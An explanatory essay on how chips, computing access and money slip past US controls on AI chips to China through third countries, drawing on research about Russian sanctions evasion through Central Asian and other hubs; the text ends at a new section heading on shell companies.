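# How Third Countries Weaken Controls on AI Chips and AI Investment

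## The controls, and how a third country can let goods or money through

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad, or before sending them to certain buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has used such controls to keep the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) away from China. It has also restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on chips and AI. But chips, computing power and money can still reach China through other countries, and some do. *Leakage* is the part of a restricted flow that still reaches the restricted party, by any route. An *intermediary jurisdiction* is a country or territory that the goods, computing power or money pass through on the way.

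### What the United States restricts

The controlled goods are the processors, mostly Nvidia's, that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models, and the servers that contain them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the aim is to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance, since AI models trained on these chips can help engineers design weapons.

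For much of the early history of the controls, BIS set a limit, Nvidia designed a chip just below it, and BIS tightened the limit. The October 2022 rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had a slower link between processors (400 gigabytes per second instead of 600), according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A year later BIS restricted those chips too, partly by using a measure called *total processing performance* (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. Nvidia followed with a weaker chip, the H20.

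For third countries, the larger change in the October 2023 rule was that licensing began to depend on who owned the buyer. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company, anywhere, with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS also required licences for more destinations, with a presumption of approval for buyers there that had no such parent.

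In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would have capped the computing power most countries could import. Exporters were due to comply from 15 May 2025, according to Congress's audit agency, the GAO. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule.

Controls on sales to China itself then tightened and loosened again. BIS imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, but by August it was approving sales on condition that the government received 15% of the proceeds. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best chip, the H200, again in return for a payment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). BIS formally changed its policy with its *Revision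 to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, and now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. Among other conditions, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American customers.

That concession covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for re-exports from third countries and for shipments to Chinese-owned firms abroad. So a company in Shenzhen could receive an H200 directly from the United States with a licence, but BIS would presume denial if the chip were going to that company's data centre in a third country.

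A senior Commerce official told Congress in July 2026 that H200 exports to China had been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China's government was also rationing the chips. It approved the first deliveries to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent only in August, under its own import licences, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

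Meanwhile exporters had become unsure whether the ownership test had survived the end of the Diffusion Rule. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that it had, and that it covers the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The guidance left an opening because it let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had "until further notice", and BIS did not define a genuine operator, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out. Since 19 November 2026 exporters have also needed licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting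 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Investment is covered by separate rules. *Outbound investment rules* forbid a country's own investors from making certain investments abroad, or require them to report those investments. President Biden ordered the American version in 2023, and the Treasury Department's 2024 rule restricts US investment in advanced chips and some kinds of AI in China. US law applies to a chip whoever owns it, but the investment rules apply to money only while an American investor is behind it, so whether they apply depends almost entirely on who is really investing.

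### Why US law still applies after a chip has left

In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress gave BIS power over exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers inside a foreign country. That alone would miss most AI chips, because factories in Taiwan make them and a server can go from there to Malaysia without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule fills this gap by applying US law to foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology, software or equipment in specified ways.

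Suppose a manufacturer sells 100 servers to a cloud company in country B. The company has no Chinese owner. It sells the servers to a local trader, who flies them to Shenzhen. US law covers all three steps, and BIS would very probably refuse a licence for the last. But two of the steps take place in B, where customs officers and police enforce B's law, which may not prohibit sending servers to China. BIS cannot inspect a warehouse there unless B agrees. BIS has even less power inside China, where it has had trouble inspecting even the users it has licensed. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by the research institute Epoch AI, notes that selling the chips is legal there.

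The controls depend heavily on the firms that sell the chips. A seller is supposed to find out who the *end user* is, the party that will actually use the chip, who may not be the buyer on the invoice. The buyer may be a *shell company*, which exists legally but does little or no business of its own. Its *beneficial owner* is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, even if the register lists someone else. BIS publishes a list of warning signs that sellers must heed, but a seller's liability for what happens later depends largely on what it knew. (Under US rules, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it.) A seller who asks few questions therefore still runs some risk, but less than one might expect.

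Spending on enforcement is also small compared with smuggling profits. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers probably made about $140 million from just three cases reported in the press, compared with an annual BIS enforcement budget of about $55 million. The profit estimate is rough because it relies on journalists' accounts of the deals, but profits would exceed the budget even if the true figure were half as large.

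Governments also have a blunter tool, *secondary sanctions*, which penalize firms or banks in third countries that deal with a sanctioned party. These need no inspectors in country B because they work through banks' fear of losing access to dollars. They are a much larger part of the sanctions on Russia than of the controls on chips.

### Four things that go by the name of evasion

*Diversion* is sending a controlled good to a user or country other than the one declared, in breach of the rules. The trader in country B is a diverter. According to CNAS, most of the Chinese chip sellers journalists interviewed used overseas shell companies and simple disguises, such as labelling servers as tea or toys. Diversion can also happen at the factory. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei, the Chinese technology company under US restrictions, used chip-design firms as go-betweens to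 get its AI chips made at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer.

Other routes are legal. *Remote access* means using chips in another country over a network, so no chips cross a border. A Chinese company that rents computing power in Malaysia gets much of what it would get from owning the machines. In April 2026, Epoch AI still described this as generally permitted if neither the customer nor the use was prohibited, so it left rented capacity out of its smuggling estimate. When BIS announced the November rule, it said remote computing through third countries must not become a way around the restrictions on shipping. A rental contract can therefore be legal one month and need a licence the next, and figures for "evasion" from different years may count different things.

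With substitution, the restricted party buys an alternative from someone else or makes its own, so nothing restricted moves. The controls gave China more reason to do this. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, concludes that they have clearly sped up China's long-standing push for self-reliance in chips. The quality of the substitutes is a separate question. Of the 22 notable AI models that CNAS counted as built exclusively in China by 2025 and whose hardware was known, only two had been trained on Chinese chips. By August 2026, James was reporting that domestic chips dominated the Chinese market. Substitution is not leakage, but if China stops wanting American chips, smuggling will fall, and a government could mistake that for better enforcement.

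Finally, a restricted firm can change its legal identity. In November 2020 Huawei sold Honor, its budget smartphone brand, to a Chinese government consortium, and reportedly handed over some of its research teams and advanced technology with it. BIS did not put Honor on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods, and Honor went back to dealing with American suppliers. Honor changed only its owner and stayed in China, but a company can also move its headquarters and parent to a third country. The ownership test of 2023 may then no longer cover it, and its purchases look like ordinary trade with that country.

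BIS tried to address part of this in September 2025 with a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed firms. It suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

A customs search can stop diversion but does nothing about a rental contract, a Chinese chip factory or a change of registered address. A claim that controls "leak" is hard to assess without knowing which of these it is about.

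### Two ways to measure leakage

A hypothetical country, R, would have bought 1,000 advanced chips this year without the control. Under the control, 50 chips get in through a neighbour, and R's own factories make another 50 of the same quality. R has no other advanced chips.

The first measure divides the leaked quantity by what would have flowed without the control, which gives 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The second divides it by the restricted party's total stock, which gives 50 out of 100, or 50%. It is therefore fair to say both that the control stopped 95% of the trade and that half of R's computing power is contraband.

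Leakage can also be high on the first measure and low on the second. If a country would have bought 100 chips without the control, smuggles in 90 and already owns 2,900 comparable ones, leakage is 90% on the first measure and 3% on the second. The control has failed almost completely, but it could have achieved little even if it had worked.

Real figures show the same spread. Analysts add up different chips in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of all the computing power in China (the second measure) but only about 3% of the world's.

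The first measure is harder to estimate because nobody can observe what China would have bought without the controls. A world share of 3% implies a world stock of around 22 million. Leakage on this measure is 30% if China would have bought a tenth of that stock, and 12% if it would have bought a quarter. Any single percentage therefore depends on an assumption about China's demand, even if the assumption is unstated.

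### Heavy trade through a hub is weak evidence

Much of the trade that looks suspicious would exist without any controls. A *re-export hub* is a place that imports goods mainly to ship them on to other countries. Singapore and Rotterdam became hubs because large ships stop there and smaller ones carry the goods onward, and because traders found warehouses, insurers and quick customs clearance in one place. A multinational may also have one regional office place all its orders, so the invoice lists a country that the servers never pass through.

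A *financial centre* is the equivalent for money. It is a jurisdiction that investment passes through because of its law, tax or secrecy, and little of the money is used there. A fund with investors from ten countries may register in the Cayman Islands simply because the islands levy no corporate income tax and lawyers in many countries know the paperwork. Some investors go there to hide, and it is hard to tell the two kinds apart from the outside.

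We can therefore learn little from the size of the flow through a place. We can learn more from a change in the flow, if it comes just after a new control and affects the controlled goods in particular. The usual method is *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose a hub's exports of controlled servers to a restricted country rise from 10 to 40 after a ban elsewhere, while its exports of uncontrolled computers to the same country rise from 10 to 15. General growth plausibly accounts for 5 of the 30 extra servers, and the ban for the other 25. This estimate is reliable only if exports of both goods would have grown by the same amount without the ban.

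*Mirror statistics* compare what one country records as exports with what its partner records as imports. If B reports 100 servers leaving for C and C reports 20 arriving, the other 80 may have gone somewhere else. Or they may still have been at sea when the year ended, or C may have recorded them as imports from the country that made them. Such gaps also occur in ordinary trade, so a sudden increase in the gap is better evidence of diversion than the gap itself.

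## How sanctioned goods reached Russia through third countries

Economists have measured leakage through hubs more closely for Russia than for any other country. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, the United States and their allies banned many exports to Russia. Using the lists of 35 countries, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues calculated in *Trade Sanctions* (2025) that by July 2024 the bans covered more than a third of Russia's pre-war imports by value. China, Turkey and Russia's neighbours in Central Asia imposed no bans. Researchers obtained Russia's customs records for individual shipments, which are rarely available for a country under sanctions.

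Most of the goods in these studies have their own customs codes, so researchers can follow tractors or laptops from one country's trade statistics to another's. AI servers share a code with ordinary servers, so the same methods track them less precisely.

### Four routes into Russia

The most obvious route is through a neighbouring country whose traders resell the goods to Russia. Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs-free bloc with Russia, the Eurasian Economic Union. If a German firm sells engine parts to an importer in Almaty, the importer can clear them through Kazakh customs, resell them and truck them into Russia with about as few checks as between Germany and France, and the German firm may never find out. Traders in Turkey, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) also resell goods to Russia, but they are outside the bloc, so their goods must pass through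 Russian customs, which leaves a record.

Some goods on this route never enter the country that banned them. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a smartphone designed in California and assembled in China. Before the war, a Western distributor would have sold it to Russia. Afterwards, a trader in Hong Kong, Serbia or the UAE might sell it instead, and the phone would travel much as it did before.

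Goods also reached Russia while officially in transit to Central Asia. Freight from Europe to Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan can go overland through Russia, and at first the EU allowed that. A truck could therefore leave Poland with papers for Bishkek and unload in Russia. Polish customs recorded an export to Kyrgyzstan, but Kyrgyz customs recorded nothing. This was cheaper than re-exporting goods from Central Asia because nobody had to haul them there and back. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) was the first study to measure this trade on a large scale.

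Exporters can also lie about the product. Customs offices classify goods with the six-digit codes of the Harmonized System. The EU bans exports to Russia of X-ray machines for non-medical uses (code 902219) but allows dental ones (902213), so an exporter might declare a non-medical machine as a dental one. To look for this, Chupilkin and colleagues listed 1,379 exempt products that sit next to a sanctioned one in the classification. Large-scale mislabelling should have raised sales of these products to Russia, but they fell, and by more than sales of unrelated exempt goods. Exports of these products to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan did become a little more common, but that may be honest trade, and the study concludes that mislabelling played no important part overall. Because the study covers billions of dollars of goods, it would not detect a few pallets of mislabelled processors.

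Some trade was legal because the sanctions did not cover every product. The EU banned champagne but not prosecco, and in January 2024 only 32% of EU products were under sanctions, according to *EU Exports to Russia Down to 37 Percent of Prewar Level* (2024) from the ifo Institute, an economic research centre in Munich. The ban on luxury clothing typically started at a price of €300. Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that average prices of luxury goods exported from the EU to Russia fell by about 30% relative to what they would otherwise have expected. Shippers may have switched to cheaper items or written lower prices on their invoices. Nvidia similarly designed chips to fall just under the American limits, so that it complied with the text of the rule while buyers got most of what they wanted.

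Russian buyers could also change suppliers, for instance from Japanese cars to Chinese ones. Trade economists call this substitution "trade diversion". CEPII (2025), a French research centre, treats circumvention as a special case of it, in which the sanctioned product itself arrives through another country.

### Comparing two customs records

Most of this research uses a method from work on smuggling into China. In 2004 the economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product. The gap was wider for products that China taxed more heavily. Clerical error does not explain this, because clerks have no reason to make more mistakes on highly taxed goods. In *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (2008), Fisman, Wei and Peter Moustakerski found that the higher the Chinese tariff on a product, the larger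 the share that went to China through Hong Kong, although that route brought no legal tax advantage. Teti and Wanner (2025) cite that paper in *Dodging Trade Sanctions*, a study of military goods.

The method that carried over is to test whether a gap grows with the reward for cheating, rather than only measure its size. With Russia, the reward comes from a ban instead of a tariff.

Chupilkin and colleagues compared export and import records for trade between the EU (with the UK) and Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Importing countries normally record slightly higher values than exporting ones, because import values include freight and insurance and because customs officers collect duty on imports. From 2017 to 2021 the two sets of records nearly matched. In 2022 the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports dropped by more than 40 percentage points, and it fell further in 2023. In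 each of those two years, more than $2 billion of recorded exports were missing from the import records. For one class of vehicle parts, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan had recorded between 89% and 110% of what exporters reported sending them, but in 2022 they recorded 30%. For certain engine parts the figure fell from 95% to 17%.

A gap that opens in the year of a war could have other causes, such as disorder at the border, so the three economists compared the drop across goods and countries. It was about 30% larger for sanctioned industrial goods than for unsanctioned goods, and 18% larger for dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Neutral countries next to the customs bloc but outside it showed a drop of only about 6%, plausibly because border officers there record whether goods leave. India, which trades heavily with both the EU and Russia but does not border the bloc, showed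 no drop.

For ordinary re-exports, the same study used a difference-in-differences design with a third comparison added. Suppose EU exports of sanctioned engine parts to Kazakhstan double after the ban, while exports of unsanctioned furniture to Kazakhstan grow by half. Engine-part exports are then a third higher than if they had grown at the same rate as furniture (2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33). The third comparison, with EU exports to the rest of the world, checks whether engine parts outgrew furniture everywhere. If exports of both goods to the rest of the world grew by 10%, they did not, and the extra third is probably connected with the ban.

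The estimates came from monthly data for 2017 to 2023. EU and UK exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by roughly 25% to 45% more than exports of other goods. The three countries' own exports of sanctioned goods to Russia more than tripled relative to their other exports. Before March 2022, exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods had followed parallel trends, as the method requires. The new supply routes appeared within two to four months.

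Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Threat of Sanctions*, studied bans imposed after April 2022 and found that trade in the affected goods had begun to fall many months earlier. Rerouting of those goods through friendly countries had also begun to rise before the bans. Traders could guess what was coming, since one country's ban on a product often preceded the same ban elsewhere. A comparison that starts from a ban's official date will therefore miss part of both the fall in trade and the rise in rerouting.

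Analysts of AI chips have since tried using mirror statistics on servers bound for Malaysia. But they have no equivalent of the clear list of several thousand products, some banned and some not, that also made the Russian case so productive to study.

### How much got through

The EU, the UK and the United States exported about $5 billion in extra sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan in total over the March–December periods of 2022 and 2023. Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that 50% to 60% of the trade that probably involved intermediaries there was lost in transit. The extra trade replaced less than 10% of the lost direct exports to Russia. *Economic Sanctions and Intermediated Trade* (2025), the published version of their work by Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, reports much the same two results. An older study by Lukaszuk found a similar share under the much narrower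 sanctions that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, when smugglers replaced perhaps 8.6% of the lost trade, more than half of it through Belarus and Kazakhstan.

The 10% is an average across products that varied widely, so it is a poor guide to whether the sanctions kept a particular item out of Russia. For more than 450 products, the extra exports to the three countries exceeded half of the drop in direct sales to Russia. For laptops, they exceeded the whole drop. For cars with large engines, exports to the three countries rose from almost nothing to $274 million, while direct sales to Russia fell by $606 million. AI chips are a narrow class of goods with a very high value per kilogram, and in that respect they are more like laptops than like the average product.

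Sanctioned goods reached Russia through more than three small countries. In their other paper, on trademarks, Chupilkin and colleagues used about 12 million import records a year from Russian customs and sorted the goods by who owned the brand. The records cover intermediaries everywhere outside the customs bloc and include Western-branded goods made in China. By 2023, rerouting had replaced about a fifth of the lost direct trade in Western-branded industrial and dual-use goods. From the middle of that year, traders in neutral countries handled close to 40% of Russia's imports of Western brands. Nearly a quarter of the sanctioned Western-branded imports involved a combination of product, brand and exporting country that had not appeared in the records before the war, so a customs officer working from a list of known smuggling routes would have missed them.

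Egorov and colleagues used Russian customs forms, which record both the country that shipped the goods and the country that made them. Russia's imports of sanctioned goods from the countries that had banned them fell by 55% relative to other imports, and the fall reached 72% by December 2023. Imports of the same products from friendly countries rose by nearly 150%. Almost all of that rise was in goods made outside the country that shipped them, and about two-thirds of it was in goods made in the sanctioning countries. Total imports of sanctioned products still fell by 27%, so rerouting and substitution together made up about half of the loss.

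Korhonen and Simola (2024), economists at the Bank of Finland, checked the total in *High-priority battlefield items and television sets* by adding up what 40 exporting countries reported selling to Russia. Exports of sanctioned technology from the countries with bans fell from an average of $2.4 billion a month in 2021 to $0.3 billion in 2023, while those from the countries without bans rose from $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion. The combined fall is again 27%. The exact match is partly luck, because the earlier figure measures a change relative to unsanctioned goods and this one measures a simple change in dollars. But the earlier figure comes from Russian records and this one from the exporting countries' records, so it is unlikely that both are badly wrong in the same direction.

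*Evading Sanctions* (2026), by Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, gives the fullest estimate for European goods. It combines Russian customs transactions with a new dataset of EU bans and finds that at least 26% of pre-war EU exports of sanctioned products continued to reach Russia through third countries. This is leakage on the first of the two measures, using pre-war trade as an estimate of what would have flowed without the bans. The figure is roughly consistent with the other estimates. If half of the lost trade was replaced, and two-thirds of the replacement was goods from the sanctioning countries, then about a third of the lost trade returned through third countries. With a loss of 55% to 72%, that is 18% to 24% of the original trade.

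The same paper finds that the bans raised the effective cost of trade from the EU to Russia by about 27%. This is far from a prohibition, but on the common assumption that a 1% increase in cost reduces trade by about 5%, it would leave only about 30% of the original trade.

Most of these figures are in money, and evasion raises prices, so a leakage rate in dollars overstates the number of machines that arrived. Chupilkin and colleagues found that Western-branded goods cost Russian importers about 25% more than the trend in comparable neutral brands would predict. The unit value of exports from Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to Russia rose by around 70%, though part of that reflects a different mix of goods.

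The studies disagree about how much Russia substituted other goods for Western ones. Egorov and colleagues found little real switching to goods made in friendly countries. Chupilkin and colleagues found that switching to neutral brands replaced 23% to 40% of the lost Western-branded industrial and dual-use goods, more than rerouting did. Sjöholm (2026), in *Chinese Export Gains, EU Export Losses, and Russian Import Reorientation*, reports a result somewhere between these, in which China's own sales covered part of the European shortfall and intermediaries covered a substantial further share. Part of the difference is probably due to method, because Egorov and colleagues control for anything that raised all of China's exports to Russia at once, so their estimate excludes a general move to Chinese goods that a count of brands would include.

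Whatever the mixture, it did not make up for what Russia lost. Revenue fell by 14%, relative to comparable firms, at firms that had imported goods before the war that were later sanctioned, and by about 20% at those in science and technology. These figures come from company accounts, so they do not depend on customs having recorded every shipment.

### Why one study found few round trips

*EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) is more encouraging for the sanctioning side. Using annual trade statistics for 2019 to 2024, Ito found that the EU's direct exports of sanctioned goods to Russia fell by 73% relative to other exports. For the 50 high-priority product codes, which cover items found in weapons, such as microelectronics and navigation equipment, the relative fall was 93%. China, India, Turkey and the countries around the Caspian Sea all sold more to Russia, but Ito found only limited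 evidence that they were passing on European goods and concluded that they were mostly acting as alternative suppliers.

If Turkey is a conduit, then when it buys more of a product from the EU, it should also sell more of that product to Russia. Ito compared these two trade flows for each six-digit product code. The relationship was positive for most hubs, and 1% more imports from the EU mostly went with about 0.02% to 0.03% more exports to Russia. For example, if Turkey bought $100 million of a product from Germany and sold $20 million of it to Russia, another $10 million of purchases would go with about $50,000 of extra sales to Russia.

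This would be strong evidence against rerouting if the test detected rerouting well, but there are reasons to doubt that it does. The test misses goods lost in transit, because they appear in neither the hub's imports nor its exports. Turkey and China buy European goods mainly for their own use, so passing 2% of them on to Russia would hardly change the pattern across products. Ito notes that six-digit trade statistics do not distinguish a German pump from a Turkish one. The calculation also leaves out Hong Kong, the UAE, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan. However, the equation has no separate term for a general jump in a hub's sales of sanctioned goods to Russia, so the coefficient may also include some of the hub's own products, which would overstate rerouting.

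Scheckenhofer and colleagues had transaction records from Russia's side of the border, and Egorov and colleagues could read the country of manufacture off the customs form. These records are much better evidence of whose goods arrived than a correlation between two sets of annual totals. Importers who lied on the form to conceal a product's origin, for example by declaring a German pump as Turkish, would make rerouting look smaller than it was. For the high-priority goods, even Ito's links are about three times as strong through Turkey (0.08) and India (0.09).

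Ito's paper does have one advantage, which is that its data run to the end of 2024.

### What cut the flow

Hub governments had little reason to act on their own. Chupilkin and colleagues calculated that the extra trade from Western countries was worth 8% to 11% of annual GDP in Armenia and Kyrgyzstan in 2022. With Chinese and Turkish goods included, it reached as much as 90% of GDP in Kyrgyzstan. *Dealing with Third-Country Involvement in Sanctions Evasion* (2025), from the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, notes that third countries are neither subject to the sanctions nor obliged to enforce them. So the sanctioning governments had to give traders, banks and officials abroad more to lose.

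The ban on transit is the first measure to have been tested reasonably well. In February 2023 the EU stopped dual-use goods from crossing Russia on the way to other countries, and that June it added industrial goods. Chupilkin and colleagues found that less dual-use trade vanished in transit in 2023 than the trend in other goods would have predicted, while industrial and luxury goods showed no such change. The war, the rouble and the Kazakh economy affected all of these goods, but the February rule affected only dual-use goods, which makes the comparison useful. The ban did not end diversion. It also harms honest importers in landlocked Kyrgyzstan, who need the road through Russia, and that harm would be hard to justify in other settings.

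In December 2023 President Biden signed an order that allowed the US Treasury to cut off foreign banks from the American financial system if they handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. That month the EU also adopted the no-re-export clause, which from March 2024 required its exporters of the most sensitive goods to ban resale to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most third countries. Around the same time, American and European officials pressed the hubs directly, and the EU extended its export ban to all 42 categories of goods relevant to the military.

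*The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* (2026), by Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, attributes the bans' weak results in 2022 and 2023 to gaps in the bans. When the EU closed the gaps, direct exports stopped, but the goods went by indirect routes at a cost only 19% higher. After stronger enforcement and political pressure on the intermediary countries in early 2024, exports fell to 8% of their pre-war level. According to a report on the research by osna.fm, a German news site, monthly exports averaged between 13% and 24% of their pre-war level from September 2022 to January 2024, and about 6% in the last three months of 2024.

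The fall was by at least half and possibly by three-quarters. The brief does not establish which of the measures caused it. They came within a few months of each other and applied to the same goods, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Egorov and colleagues conclude from the scale of rerouting that sanctions depend on a credible threat to intermediaries. That is a sensible inference, but their data cannot show the effect of the threat to the banks because they end in December 2023, the month it was made.

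The argument that banks restrained this trade rests on a mechanism and some indirect evidence. A trader in Istanbul who sells European electronics to a Russian buyer, for example, has to receive the money through a Turkish bank, and that bank needs an account with an American bank to do any business in dollars. The Russian payment might earn the Turkish bank a few thousand dollars in fees, but losing the American account could destroy it. So it delays the payment, asks for papers or closes the trader's account, even though no Turkish law forbids the sale. The trader can look for a smaller bank or another middleman, but either will charge for the risk.

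Chupilkin and colleagues found similar evidence from before the 2023 order. Some goods usually trade on a letter of credit, in which a bank guarantees payment and has to check the customer. The extra exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan were much smaller for these goods than for those that usually trade without one. They also cite a study of French firms after 2014, which found that firms whose banks had more reason to worry about American enforcement became less likely to invoice Russian customers in dollars. Both results suggest that traders in sanctioned goods avoid banks that scrutinize their transactions, though neither is about the 2023 order.

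Threats can also reduce trade that nobody has banned. According to *Threat of Sanctions*, the escalation after April 2022 reduced Russia's imports by nearly $36 billion over 2022 and 2023, or about a month and a half's worth. Two-thirds of the lost imports were goods that no country had sanctioned but that looked likely to be sanctioned next. These were threats of export bans, so the result does not apply directly to banks, but it makes it more plausible that a threat could work before anyone carried it out.

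The no-re-export clause is probably weaker. It binds the buyer in Istanbul but not whoever buys from that buyer, and it helps only if the European seller learns of a re-export and is willing to lose a customer. None of these studies separates the clause's effect from that of the other measures.

Since June 2023 the EU's anti-circumvention tool has let it ban exports of particular goods to a whole country that it suspects of passing them on to Russia. The Commission first proposed using the tool on 6 February 2026, as part of the twentieth package of sanctions, according to *European weapons still reach Russia. More than a third pass through Turkey* (De La Feld, 2026). The hesitation is understandable, because such a ban also hits every honest buyer in the country. Since November 2026 the United States has applied a milder version of the same approach by requiring licences for chips going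 to Malaysia, Singapore and several other countries.

Pressure on a few places would probably make the sanctions much more effective. Four places handled 85% of the European military goods that still reached Russia through intermediaries: Turkey (36%), China (23%), Hong Kong (16%) and the UAE (10%). *Evading Sanctions* estimates the effect of evasion with a trade model in which traders choose their routes. On a scale where Russia's loss of real income under perfectly enforced bans is 100, the loss is 78 with evasion at the observed level. It would have been 45 if evaders had faced only the extra transport and trading costs of the detour, so the sanctioning countries added 33 by making evasion riskier and more troublesome. In the model, closing five hubs would reduce Russian imports by a further 10 percentage points and raise the loss by 22%, to about 95 if the increase starts from the observed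 78.

These results come from a model, and closing a hub is harder in practice. Turkey is a NATO member, and two of the other three places on ifo's list are China and Hong Kong. Washington can pressure banks in Istanbul and Dubai far more easily than it can make Beijing police the trade, and China is the destination for the AI chips. Secondary sanctions on chip middlemen would have to influence banks in places like Malaysia and Singapore, which have a lot to lose.

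### Did the goods find other routes?

The 6% and 8% figures cover only what researchers can observe. Feodora Teti, who co-wrote the brief, told reporters that the tighter bans had reduced *observable* circumvention and that the study captures only indirect exports through intermediaries. Circumvention could really have fallen, or the goods could have moved to routes the data do not cover.

Russian customs records exclude trade within the Eurasian Economic Union and have gaps from May 2024 onwards, according to *Trade Redirection and Circumvention Evaluation Ranking* (2026), by Björtvedt, founder of the Norwegian trade-risk firm Corisk, and Perrotta Berlin of the Stockholm School of Economics. The records for late 2024 would therefore show a fall in rerouting whether or not one had happened. Researchers can use the hubs' export statistics instead, but a government under American pressure has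 reasons to record fewer sales to Russia. An earlier comparison of Russian customs data with partner countries' figures, cited by Korhonen and Simola, found similar trends for all technology goods except semiconductors, so these methods may work less well for chips.

Ito's results are a partial check on the policy brief, because they use data from partner countries rather than Russian records and cover all of 2024. Kazakhstan's and Azerbaijan's exports of dual-use goods to Russia were clearly above their old pattern in 2022 and 2023, but no longer in 2024. This agrees with the policy brief, so the route through the Caspian countries probably did shrink. However, China's exports to Russia stayed above the old pattern in some categories, and EU exports of high-priority goods to China were unusually high in 2024, as they had been in 2022. Some of those goods may have gone on to Russia, but they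 may equally have been for Chinese factories.

After the sanctioning countries closed the route through Belarus, evasion routes became longer and shifted east, where European authorities find them harder to police, according to a presentation by Bjørtvedt (2025). Longer routes cost more, and the presentation also describes Russian imports declining as their costs rise quickly. Closing a route can therefore reduce trade even when traders find another. But each additional stop makes the goods harder to recognise as European, and a study that counts only one intermediary between the EU and Russia would not count them.

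Evidence from the battlefield is difficult to interpret. In February 2026, Zander (2026) reported from Kyiv in *European components still found in Russian weapons* that downed missiles and drones still contained European parts, and that Ukrainian officials said Western chips were still arriving through third countries. De La Feld wrote that European media had traced the Western components in Russia's Geran-2 drones to China, Hong Kong and a few other countries. A part in a missile that fell in 2026 may have left Europe in 2021, so such finds don't show when the trade took place. They do show that a low leakage rate can be enough to supply an army, because a drone needs only a handful of chips and an army can fight with a small fraction of its country's former imports. Training a large AI model takes thousands of processors running together for weeks, so having to rely on leakage of 6% or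 8% would hurt an AI developer's plans much more than it has hurt Russia's drone production.

Trade in non-military goods through China was still large. Tens of thousands of new cars were going to Russia despite the sanctions, most of them from China and some of them German brands, according to Table.Media's *Despite sanctions* (2026).

The most recent warning sign is in the UAE. Björtvedt and Perrotta Berlin flag Western exports to third countries that are more than 20% above their 2019–2021 baseline. They found what they call massive growth in the UAE's imports from the United States, Japan, France, Italy and others in the last quarter of 2025. Their figures combine all goods, and the UAE has other reasons to import more, since it is building data centres and expanding its ports. Determining whether the goods went on to Russia would require either the UAE's re-export records by product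 or the Russian customs data, which have been incomplete since May 2024.

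## Shell companies and the search for the real owner

Customs records show where goods went, but they rarely show who ultimately owned the company that bought them. American controls on AI chips depend on this information, because a seller can apply the 2023 ownership test only if it can identify the buyer's ultimate parent.

### How an owner drops out of sight

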